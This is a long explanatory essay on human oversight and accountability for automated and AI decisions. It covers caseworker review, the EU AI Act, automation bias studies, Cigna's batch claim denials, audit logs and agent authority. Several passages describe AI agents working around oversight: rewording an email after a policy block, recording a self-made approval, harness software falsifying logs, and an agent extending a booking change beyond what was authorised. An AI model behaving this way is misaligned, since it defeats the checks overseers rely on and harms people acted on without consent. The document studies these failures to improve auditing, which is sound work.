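Her review spares 2,940 people a demand for money they do not owe, but 1,960 of the 3,580 notices (55%) are still wrong. Under the costs assumed earlier, a demand is worth sending only if it is more than 60% likely to be correct, and the flags she approves are 45% likely to be correct. If she still approved 90% of the correct flags, she would have to reject 78% of the wrong ones to reach that threshold.

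She rejects 47% of all flags, so her approval rate alone would not alert her manager to the problem.

### When approval is more than a signature

To find a wrong flag, the caseworker needs evidence that does not come from the model, such as the claimant's payslips. She also needs to know enough to interpret that evidence, such as how the benefit treats holiday pay or a second job.

At ten minutes a file, one person would need about 28 forty-hour weeks to read the payslips behind 6,700 flags. If the office gives her one week, she has 21 seconds for each flag.

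The reviewer must also have the power to refuse, in practice as well as formally. If approving a flag takes one click and rejecting it requires a written justification, every refusal takes time she may not have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort.

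Finally, the review has to come before the letter goes out, while a refusal can still prevent the harm.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act tells suppliers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. It will apply to systems like the benefits model from December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, covers the five conditions unevenly:

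| Condition | What Article 14 says about a system like the benefits model |
|---|---|
| Independent evidence | Nothing explicit |
| Competence | The system must enable overseers to understand its capacities and limits and interpret its output correctly |
| Time | Nothing explicit |
| Power to refuse | Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system |
| Review before the effect | Oversight must be possible while the system is in use, but nobody has to approve each decision |

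The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

For other high-risk systems, Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with competence, training and authority. A court could also decide that nobody can oversee a system "effectively" in 21 seconds per file, or without the payslips. But a benefits office that reads only the list in Article 14 will find no mention of time or independent evidence.

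The AI Act requires suppliers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of that phrase, argues that the Act's focus on suppliers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. An inspector can check that the manual contains a warning, but can hardly check whether a caseworker has it in mind on her two-hundredth file. Even if she does, she cannot tell from the warning which flags are wrong.

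### The argument for a human in the loop

The case for requiring a person's approval rests on five premises:

1. AI systems make mistakes, and some of those mistakes do serious harm.
2. A person can find out things about a case that the system did not take into account.
3. With that knowledge, she can often tell which outputs are wrong.
4. She will reject those outputs, and her rejection will stop the action.
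5. The harm she prevents is greater than the cost of her time, the delay, and the correct outputs she rejects.

If all five hold, requiring her approval gives better results than letting the system act alone. Policymakers also justify the requirement by appealing to human dignity, arguing that a person should not be subject to a machine's judgement. That argument applies whatever the error rates, but only if someone actually considers the case.

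Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, disputes the premise that people can tell which outputs are wrong. He surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by software, 14 relied on human discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that all three approaches assume people can oversee algorithms, and that most of the evidence contradicts this. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges often override pretrial risk tools, but frequently to detain people the tools had recommended releasing.

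Green's second criticism is that such rules make a faulty system easier to adopt, because the promise of human review reassures the public without fixing the system. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, so there is no reason to use one that is not allowed to change any.

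He also argues that overseeing an algorithm is harder for people than the task it took over. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes.

This objection is stronger against some uses than others. The caseworker could not pick out the 2,000 overpaid claimants from 100,000 files, but she only has to read one claimant's payslips, which were not part of the model's input. A judge looking at a risk score has no equivalent document, because nothing in the file records whether the defendant will reoffend. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff were able to override many of its errors.

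### How people and AI perform together

The broadest evidence comes from two syntheses by the same team. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined over 100 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, humans and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone (Hedges' *g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' *g* expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Combining them improved results where humans alone were better than the AI, and worsened results where the AI alone was better.

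*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). But in the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and the AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

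If an office's caseworkers decide everything by hand, giving them AI help will probably improve their accuracy. If the office already has a system that outperforms them, the average results give no reason to expect that adding a caseworker will make decisions more accurate. However, the results varied greatly between experiments, which covered many kinds of joint work besides approving or refusing an output. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, but it favours having the model choose the files and a caseworker check the payslips over having both judge the same data.

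Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, ran an experiment in a setting much closer to a benefits office. They gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food assistance rules. A control group of 31 answered unaided and got 49% right. The other 94 saw a chatbot suggestion with every question, and the researchers varied the share of correct suggestions from 53% to 100%. When 96% to 100% of the suggestions were correct, caseworkers got about 76% right.

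The researchers then looked at 35 questions for which some caseworkers had seen a wrong suggestion. Accuracy was 38% without a suggestion and 73% with a correct one. A wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points. On easy questions, where unaided caseworkers did best, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds, though only four of the questions were easy.

The caseworkers couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04. They also ignored much good advice. On hard questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right scored only 65%, though they would have scored 100% by always agreeing with it.

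The researchers in the experiment asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, which removed one of the conditions for effective oversight. A caseworker with the policy manual open might have caught more of the errors. But people can still miss errors when they have the evidence. In an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious mammograms looked, and saw an AI's suggested rating for each one. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that when the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists, and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

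Other groups defer much less. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found automation bias, defined as following incorrect AI advice, in 9.0% of cases among the general public and 3.9% among US military cadets at West Point. Training and experience may have helped the cadets resist incorrect advice, but did not seem to make them more willing to accept correct advice. These percentages come from a different kind of task, so they don't show that cadets would make better reviewers than radiologists.

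### Measures that reduce deference

The best-supported measure is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which reviews earlier research, lists this among the methods that reduce over-reliance, and Green calls it promising. The experiments he cites date from 2019 and 2021, so they are weak evidence of how people respond to a fluent modern chatbot.

At the benefits office, the caseworker could work out the claimant's entitlement from the payslips and record it before the software shows her the suspected debt of £600. She would still know that the model had flagged the file. To hide that, the office could mix in files the model did not flag. This would take more reviewing time but would show how many overpayments the model misses.

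Explanations have a mixed record. Green cites studies in which they led people to trust wrong recommendations more. *Trusting the Tool* describes research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. In the 2026 synthesis, people gained more from AI that provided explanations. These findings can be compatible because an explanation that makes people accept more advice, right or wrong, will improve their average score when the advice is usually right. It may still make a reviewer worse at catching the wrong recommendations.

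Gosciak and colleagues see some promise in quoting the relevant policy word for word so that a caseworker can check the answer, but they have not yet reported whether this improves accuracy. They are more doubtful about warnings, which have had little effect and may discourage people from following good advice. Confidence scores may not help when people and the model make similar mistakes. According to Green, training reduces automation bias but does not remove it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, describes the evidence on time pressure as inconclusive, so an office that doubles the time per file should measure whether its caseworkers catch more errors.

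### Who takes the blame

If the caseworker approves 1,960 wrong notices, her name is on every one. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied accidents involving automated systems and how the media covered them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation "at the expense of the nearest human operator", in the words of EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers.

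Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a plainly incorrect facial recognition match. Representatives of the three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, as did the police chief, who said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed." The department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. But the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

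An operator can be careless, and the Detroit investigation was poor. But an investigator cannot tell from an approval alone whether the reviewer ignored the payslips or never had them. If the office records what evidence the reviewer saw and how long she had, the investigator can tell whether she was careless or her managers gave her too little evidence or time to do the job.

### Justifying the arrangement in advance

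Green proposes that an agency should have to justify the whole arrangement of person and algorithm before it starts, rather than simply remove the person. The agency would first explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision. He would prohibit some uses outright, such as predictive policing. For the rest, the algorithm's role would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Working out a debt from payslips needs little discretion, so a very accurate system might do it alone. For a model whose flags are right only 27% of the time, Green's default would be for people to decide, using the model only if research showed that it helped them.

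The agency would also have to show by experiment, first with members of the public and then with practitioners, that its staff can do the oversight it describes. It would then publish the results and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. Green takes Cambridge, Massachusetts, as a model, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

The benefits office could run such a test cheaply by adding 200 flags it knows to be wrong to a trial batch, without telling the caseworkers which ones they are. If the caseworkers reject 120 of these, the office can estimate that they catch 60% of wrong flags, give or take about 7 percentage points. It would then know, before sending any letters, that more than half of its notices would be wrong.

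Green also wants monitoring after the launch, because caseworkers may be more careful in a trial than in their sixth month on the job. Experiments cost money, and regulators may accept cheaper tests. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests under the AI Act, from simple checklists to expensive studies of whether oversight works. In the running example, a checklist would record that the office has a reviewer and an override button. Green's criticism could also apply to his own remedy, since a council that approves a report it has not understood makes a bad system look legitimate, much as a caseworker's signature does.

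### Cigna's PxDx reviews

Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, has a process called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Software checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one for which Cigna considers the test or treatment appropriate. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that when it was not, company doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Internal documents showed over 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took ten seconds.

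On this account, the doctors had medical training, signed before the denial went out, and presumably could have refused. But they lacked the patient's records and the time to read them. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who developed the process, told ProPublica that these claims were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that".

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that PxDx lets doctors reject claims without examining them. On its website, Cigna says PxDx is simple sorting technology that matches codes without using algorithms or AI. It says the process is largely based on those used by Medicare, the federal insurance programme. It also says that most patients pay nothing extra after a denial, because clinics in its network should not bill them, and that nobody goes without care because of the review, since it happens after treatment.

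The oversight problem is much the same whether or not the software counts as AI, because a doctor who sees only the result of a code match has no independent evidence about the patient. Cigna's better defence, that some denials need no medical judgement, fits claims with the wrong code, which can be sent back without reading the patient's history. ProPublica reports that Medicare's automatic system rejects claims for incorrect coding but not on medical grounds. Cigna's letter to Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland doctor, however, said that his $350 vitamin D test was not "medically necessary", which is a judgement about him. The test had found a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, and Cigna paid only after an outside reviewer found the test justified.

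One reversed denial does not show how many of the 300,000 were wrong. Cigna's estimate that 5% of patients would appeal does not show this either, because people often pay a small bill to avoid the trouble of appealing.

The main obstacle to proper review is its cost. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial in the ordinary way can cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of these claims are worth. Muney said it had been cheaper for Cigna to pay them. An insurer can pay such claims, spend more on reviews than it saves, or openly let software deny them and defend the rule it uses. Many states rule out the last option for denials on medical grounds by requiring a doctor's review. Having a doctor sign after 1.2 seconds saves the insurer money while giving the patient the impression that the doctor considered the case.

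No trial has yet tested these allegations. Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, arguing that state law required it to examine each claim individually. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case go ahead but dismissed the claims for denied benefits, with permission to amend them (Bloomberg Government, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead*, 2025). He also accepted that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment (InsuranceNewsNet, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*).

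Another plaintiff left the case in August 2026, leaving two, according to the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026). By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed that the plaintiffs apply on 29 October 2026 to represent a wider class of patients, with Cigna's reply due in January 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A parallel class action over PxDx in Connecticut shares witnesses and documents with this case.

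## Formal accounts of accountability

Cigna has handed over 2.1 million pages, but they will help a court judge its doctors' reviews only if they show what each doctor saw and did. An audit record is stored evidence that someone can later use to reconstruct and check a decision or action. Computer scientists have tried to specify what such a record must contain and what anyone can prove from it about compliance and responsibility.

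### The five parts of an audit verdict

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, write the result of an audit as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). For the claimant who supposedly owes £600, the five parts might be:

| Part | What the auditor has to establish | In the benefits case |
|---|---|---|
| s | The action | The office sent a notice demanding £600 |
| c | Its context | One caseworker had rejected the flag, and the software then passed it to another |
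| ν | Whether the action complied with a stated policy | The second caseworker had the authority to approve the notice |
| r | Who or what was responsible | The model flagged the claim, the caseworker approved the notice and the software sent it |
| σ | What protects the record from alteration | The software signs each entry |

Context is easy to leave out. In Nian and colleagues' example, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent changes the content and tries again, and a person approves the new version. An auditor who sees only the sent email cannot tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or worked around the policy.

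A log can also list every action but omit details an auditor needs, such as the question an agent sent to a database and the answer it received. Nian and colleagues therefore measure separately how many relevant actions the log records and how many of the necessary details it keeps for each one.

Their framework covers only policies that a machine can check, such as "a caseworker must approve every notice before it goes out". It cannot be used to check whether the caseworker considered the payslips carefully.

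### One missing field

Suppose office policy requires a caseworker whose limit covers the debt to approve each notice. The record of the £600 notice contains the claimant's reference number, the amount, the time the letter went out and the entry "approved 14:32". It does not show whether the approver was a caseworker with a £1,000 limit, a trainee with no power to raise debts, or the software itself.

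The auditor cannot report compliance or a violation, so the policy is undecidable for this notice. Nian and colleagues prove more generally that a policy is undecidable if any field an auditor needs to decide it is missing from every entry that bears on the policy, however many other events the system logged. Their proof is that pooling all the entries does not supply a field that none of them contains.

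If the office's software has no field for the approver's name, the name will be missing from the records of all 3,580 notices that its caseworkers approved, even if the software logs every page they opened. Nian and colleagues accept that this result is not deep, but it gives the office a reason to list the fields its policies need before it sends the first letter.

The result depends on which fields count as necessary. If the notice had demanded £5,000 and nobody in the office could approve more than £1,000, the auditor could find a violation without knowing the approver's name. An office that treated every field mentioned in its policy as necessary would wrongly call that case undecidable.

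### The cost of recording, and what auditors can recover later

Recording these details need not slow an AI agent much. Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs. Aegis allows the call, blocks it or sends it to a person, and writes a signed record of the result. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

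Those times do not include the wait for a person's approval. Aegis is also more reliable at recording which agent made a call than who asked that agent to act, so it provides only a partial record of the responsibility chain.

When logs are missing, an auditor may be able to recover some information from the text that agents wrote. In one method, each agent's choice of words carries a hidden statistical signal linked to a secret key. In tests with four to six agents, an auditor with the keys could attribute 82% to 87% of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, agent-level attribution fell to between 22% and 24%, which is much too low to hold a particular agent responsible, though other methods reached at most about 4%.

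The method works only if developers build the signal in before the agents write anything. It would not help with the £600 notice, because a caseworker who clicks "approve" leaves no text to analyse.

Nian and colleagues developed the tools behind all these results themselves. The tests show that parts of an audit are feasible, but the researchers have not yet carried out a complete audit of a single deployed system.

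### When the audited party keeps the only log

An office may want to prove that a caseworker approved every notice it sent in March. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argue that nobody can check a claim like this until it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. A checker can then conclude that the records support the claim, contradict it or leave it undecidable.

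Zhao and colleagues' "same records" lemma concerns two possible histories that leave identical records. If a claim is true in one history and false in the other, no sound rule can support or contradict it, because either verdict would be wrong in one of them.

Suppose the office's log lists two notices, both properly approved. The office may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third without approval and left it out of the log. The auditor sees the same two entries in either case. An office that followed its policy therefore cannot prove this from its log alone, so honest offices also have a reason to want an independent record.

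Zhao and colleagues illustrate the problem with a firm whose AI agent emails documents to people outside it. The policy requires a signed-in person to approve the recipient and the exact attachment before each email goes out. The agent logs what it did, an authorisation server logs approvals, and a mail gateway logs deliveries. In March, four emails raise different problems:

| Email | Agent's log | Approval server's log | Gateway's log | Finding |
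|---|---|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | Refers to an approval | Matching approval | Matching delivery four seconds later | Complied |
| tx-23 | Shows a confirmation in the agent's own chat window | Complete, with no approval | Delivery | Violated the policy |
| tx-31 | Refers to no approval | Lost for that hour | Delivery | Undecidable |
| A fourth email | No entry | No matching approval | Delivery from the agent's account | Undecidable |

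The violation in tx-23 alone contradicts the claim that every email complied. The user may have clicked "yes" in the chat window, but the policy required an approval that the agent could not write for itself. For tx-31, the approval may be missing because a log was lost rather than because no decision was made, so reporting a violation would be a mistake.

Without the gateway, the auditor would not know that the fourth email existed. The gateway shows that someone sent it, but not whether the agent did, because a person could have used the same account. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the gateway also record which program sent each email.

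A single proven exception can contradict a claim, but supporting the claim takes evidence that no action went unrecorded. At the benefits office, a mailing contractor could provide some of that evidence if every notice had to go through it. If the office logged 3,580 notices and the contractor posted 3,600, the office would have at least 20 letters to explain. The auditor should also compare reference numbers, because the totals would still match if one logged notice was never posted and one posted notice was never logged.

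### What a tamper-evident log protects

Many proposals for trustworthy logs rely on hashes, which are short fingerprints of files that change if the files change. In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the previous one, so a later edit breaks the chain. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute the chain after an edit, so an outside party should hold a copy of a recent hash.

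A hash chain protects log entries after the system writes them, but it cannot show that the entries were true or that none were missing. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this by making the software that runs an AI coding agent falsify its log. The software omitted the model's reply in 14 runs and invented a sentence in another 14, and the hash chain passed verification in all 28.

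Logs can omit things by accident. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, had left out some of the model's tool calls in 19 of 28 unmodified runs. For example, when the model sent several calls at once, SWE-agent rejected them and recorded neither the calls nor the rejection, yet the log still looked complete. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

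Reading a log carefully does not reliably show whether it has been altered. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 logs, the best AI reader flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. A panel of people flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals. Another model flagged 85% of the altered logs, but also 42% of the originals.

Dai and colleagues had much better results with a second recorder outside the agent's software. It logged the messages between that software and the model, the programs the agent started and the files it changed. They compared this log with the agent's own. Entries found only in the second log counted as omissions, and entries found only in the agent's log counted as fabrications or changes. With the comparison rules fixed in advance, this method found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

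The method can still miss false entries. When Dai and colleagues gave another model the rules and asked it to add false entries, all 35 false entries that reused a genuine sentence from the log passed. A small fix stopped every attempt in a second round. The tests covered only coding tasks of up to seven minutes, so they do not show how well the method would work in a benefits office.

Whether the second recorder is independent depends on who controls it, because a department that runs both recorders can change both records. Dai and colleagues could rule out such changes to the model's messages in 84 runs, because the model's supplier had its own copies of all 708 calls, which matched the researchers' copies exactly. A mailing contractor's records would help the benefits office's auditor for the same reason, if the office could not edit them.

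### Proving that an office followed its rule

A complete log may reveal more than an office wants to publish. If the benefits office announced exactly which payroll mismatches trigger a review, some people could arrange their declarations to avoid it. But if it keeps the rule secret, a claimant may suspect that an official singled her out.

In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) proposed using two cryptographic methods to show what they call procedural regularity, meaning that an office applied an announced set of rules consistently in every case.

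A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. An office puts its rule and a secret key through a mathematical function and publishes the resulting short code. Nobody can work out the rule from the code, and the office cannot later produce a different rule that matches it. A court can order the office to reveal the rule and the key, and then check them against the code.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The office publishes commitments to its rule, a claimant's data and the result, then proves that applying the rule to the data gives the result. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the rule, her income or the result. If an official secretly used a harsher rule for her, the office could not produce a valid proof for the rule it committed to.

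The same methods can prove some facts about the rule itself, for instance that a credit score would not have changed if the applicant's gender had been different. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applies them to secret surveillance. Judges, police and companies publish commitments to what they did and prove that their behaviour was consistent, without alerting the people under investigation.

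These methods must be built into the system from the start, and they cannot force an office to open an envelope. If the office destroys the key, observers will know that it has misbehaved but not what it was hiding. Kroll and colleagues suggest that a court could then assume the worst about the missing contents.

Kroll and colleagues also stress that following a rule consistently does not show that the rule is lawful or sensible. Australia could have committed to Robodebt's averaging formula in 2015 and proved that it applied the formula correctly to everyone, but the debts would still have been unlawful.

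A valid proof does not show that the data were true either. If an employer entered someone else's pay under the claimant's name, applying the rule to that figure would produce a valid proof of an incorrect debt.

The method is better suited to choosing whom to review than to calculating what someone owes. An office has good reason to hide how it selects claims for checking, but little reason to hide how it calculated a £600 debt. The claimant needs to see that calculation to find a mistake in it.

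### Who caused the notice?

An auditor who knows exactly what happened may still not know who was responsible. The usual test of a cause is whether the outcome would have happened without it. Suppose a notice needs approval from two of three caseworkers, and all three approve it. If any one of them had refused, the notice would still have gone out, so by this test no single approval caused it.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual cause that avoids this result. Roughly, an act is a cause if the outcome would have depended on it had some other facts been different. Further conditions exclude changes that would create a false connection. If one of the other two caseworkers had refused, the notice would have depended on each remaining approval, so all three approvals count as causes.

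In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern define an act's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on the act. An act that was not a cause of the outcome has a degree of 0.

| Who approves the notice | k for each approver | Degree for each approver |
|---|---|---|
| All three caseworkers | 1 | 1/2 |
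| Exactly two | 0 | 1 (and 0 for the one who refused) |

Chockler and Halpern illustrate degree of responsibility with an election. If a candidate wins 11–0, each voter has a degree of 1/6, because five others would have to switch before one vote could change the result. If he wins 6–5, each of his six voters has a degree of 1. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that the measure broadly matches how people assign responsibility.

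In general, if a notice needs m approvals and receives n, each approver's degree is 1/(n − m + 1). An office could therefore reduce everyone's degree by asking more people to approve, without changing the letter the claimant receives. If ten caseworkers approved a notice that needed two approvals, each would have a degree of 1/9.

The degrees are not shares of responsibility, since they add up to 1.5 when all three caseworkers approve and to 2 when only two do. Du and Chen (2026), who use the measure to analyse accidents involving several AI agents, make the same point in *Audita*. If a notice needs a flag from the model, one caseworker's approval and a program to send it, all three steps have a degree of 1. A court could not work out from these degrees how to divide compensation between the office and its software supplier.

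The answer also depends on how someone models the events. Suppose the software sends the notice as soon as two caseworkers have approved it, and the third approves an hour later. A model that includes the timing gives the late approval a degree of 0, while one that records only the three approvals gives it 1/2. Even with the timing included, the first two approvers could each have a degree of 1 or 1/2, depending on whether the modeller may consider a case in which one of them refuses and the software somehow ignores the third approval.

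Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, accepts that there need not be one right model and considers this an advantage, because people can then argue about which model better describes what happened. To argue about the notice in this way, they need a record of when each approval arrived.

### Knowledge, duty and the power to refuse

The degree of responsibility does not depend on what a person knew. Chockler and Halpern account for knowledge with a degree of blame, which averages the degree of responsibility over the situations the person considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely she thought each one was. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and none of them knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. If each thinks he is as likely as the rest to have the live bullets, all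 ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

Suppose a caseworker is certain that both her colleagues will approve a notice, which would make her degree of responsibility for it 1/2. If she knows that 73% of flags are wrong, her degree of blame for a wrongful notice is 0.73 × 1/2, or about 0.37. If her manager has told her that only 1% are wrong, her degree of blame is 0.01 × 1/2, or 0.005.

A lawyer might reply that she should have known the true figure. Chockler and Halpern allow for this by calculating blame from what a person should have believed, but their formula cannot determine what she should have believed. Someone would have to find out whether the office had given her the error rate or had any reason to think she would look for it.

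They also deliberately leave out intentions and the other actions a person could have taken. A caseworker who ignores the payslips and one who never receives them can therefore have the same degree of responsibility. A number that looks precise could make it easier to blame the nearest operator for a decision that her managers left her no time to check.

Du and Chen's system, Audita, adds duty to the analysis. It reports which duties someone had, whether they broke any, whether the breach made a difference and what harm followed. It finds someone culpable only if they broke a recorded duty and the breach helped to cause the harm.

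Some formal accounts consider duties as well as causation because a malicious insider could make someone else's proper conduct a cause of harm. For example, an insider could program an agent to send false debt notices whenever a colleague files an ordinary daily report. The notices would then depend on the report, giving it a degree of responsibility of 1 even though the colleague did nothing wrong. Duties also let a system account for omissions, such as a supervisor's failure to order a required stop.

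Du and Chen's proofs assume that investigators can rerun the software exactly, that people and agents influence one another only through recorded messages, and that nobody steals the keys used to sign those messages. A benefits office could not rerun a caseworker's judgement, and caseworkers may discuss a claim without recording the conversation.

Culpability under Audita also depends on which duties were recorded. If the office never recorded a duty to check payslips, a caseworker who approved a notice without checking them would not be culpable. That may be fair to her, but nobody would be culpable for leaving the duty out either, unless someone had a recorded duty to include it.

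### From a log to accountability

Nian and colleagues consider accountability achievable once an auditor can decide whether a system followed its policies and trace responsibility for any violation. Accountability in the usual sense also requires someone who can question the responsible party and impose consequences.

Kun compares the people affected by AI today with the English barons of 1215. Magna Carta provided for 25 elected barons to whom others could report the king's offences. Four of them could demand that he put an offence right, and the charter allowed the 25 to use all their power to enforce it. A log of the king's actions might have helped the barons make their case, but it would not have given them the military force to compel him.

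Kun also observes that work on accountable AI usually concentrates on requests for information and the replies, and often leaves out discussion between the two sides. A claimant may need to respond to the office's explanation, for example by pointing out that the payroll record belongs to someone else. Even a perfect record of the office's mistake will not help her if nobody there has to listen to her.

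Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events, from December 2027 for systems like the benefits model. This requirement alone does not close the gap because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, it does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. An office might log thousands of events and still omit the approver's name.

Keeping a fuller record also reduces privacy. The benefits office would have to store details of claimants' pay, and an independent recorder could create another copy. Logging how long caseworkers spend on each file would help an investigator decide whether they had enough time, but it would also put the caseworkers under constant surveillance. EU data protection law requires organisations to keep no more personal data than they need. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the conflict but do not establish which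 safeguards would protect privacy while keeping enough evidence for an audit.

Zhao and colleagues recommend that the second recorder keep only the fields needed for the verdict, with limits on who can see them and for how long. To check that each notice was approved, the mailing contractor needs its reference number and the date, not the claimant's payslips. In the email example, the gateway keeps a hash of each attachment, which is enough to show that it delivered the approved document.

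A hash does not always hide the value it was made from. If the office stored a plain hash of a debt in whole pounds, anyone who obtained it could hash every amount up to £10,000 and find the match. A commitment that includes a long random key prevents this, provided the office keeps the key secret.

The office also has to decide how long to keep the record. If it deletes the approver's name after a year to protect her privacy, and the claimant challenges the £600 debt in the second year, nobody may be able to establish whether the approver was authorised.

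## Authority and reversal when AI agents act

An auditor may ask a year later whether the person who approved a £600 debt had the authority. The system around an AI agent has to check that the agent has authority before it acts, often in a fraction of a second and with nobody watching.

### From a proposed call to an effect

Suppose a customer asks an airline's AI agent to move her Friday flight to Sunday. Her booking also covers a colleague. The change takes five steps:

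1. The model writes a tool call, a short structured text such as "change booking 4471 to Sunday".
2. The software around the model, often called the harness, reads the call and applies any checks its developers built in.
3. The harness attaches a credential, such as an access token, and sends the call to the booking server.
4. The server checks that the credential covers this kind of operation, then changes the booking.
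5. The harness passes the server's reply to the model, which chooses its next step.

The server has no record of what the customer asked for, so it will move both travellers as readily as one.

The agent has no authority to include the colleague in a joint change, because neither he nor anyone entitled to act for him asked for it. This is so even if the agent correctly infers that he is going to the same meeting and a joint change is the best plan. If a true belief or a good plan were enough to authorise the change, the agent's own judgement would set the limits of its authority, and those limits matter most when its judgement is wrong.

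### A booking change in seven stages

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, follow a delegated action through seven stages and ask whether each stage connects to the others. For the flight, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | What someone needs to establish | In the booking change |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Who authorised what | The customer may move her own seat, for a fee of up to £80 |
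| Action | Which call changed something | The call that moved booking 4471 |
| Trace | What connects the request to the effect | Her message, the fare rule, the call and the server's reply |
| Checkpoint | Where someone could still stop it | A confirmation before the agent gives up the Friday seats |
| Validation | What independent evidence supports it | A program compares the call with the fare system and the passenger list |
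| Recovery | How the airline can repair a mistake | It restores the Friday seat, or finds another if someone has bought it |
| Contestation | How an affected person gets a review | The colleague receives a reference number and a contact who can correct the booking |

The table is not in chronological order, since the checkpoint has to come before the change. Suppose the agent asks only "Shall I proceed?" The customer agrees, thinking of her own seat, and her colleague finds out about the change at the airport on Friday. Her approval never covered his seat, and he has no reference number to trace the change with. Yet the airline would pass a checklist of features, because it has a complete log, a human approval and a complaints form.

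Shi and DiFranzo do not want seven prompts for every action. Searching for flights changes nothing, so it may need no checkpoint at all.

They also examined 63 public documents about agents, made up of 46 research papers and 17 other items such as technical documentation and engineering notes. They recorded how clearly each document described the following functions:

| Function | Clear | Partial | Unclear or absent |
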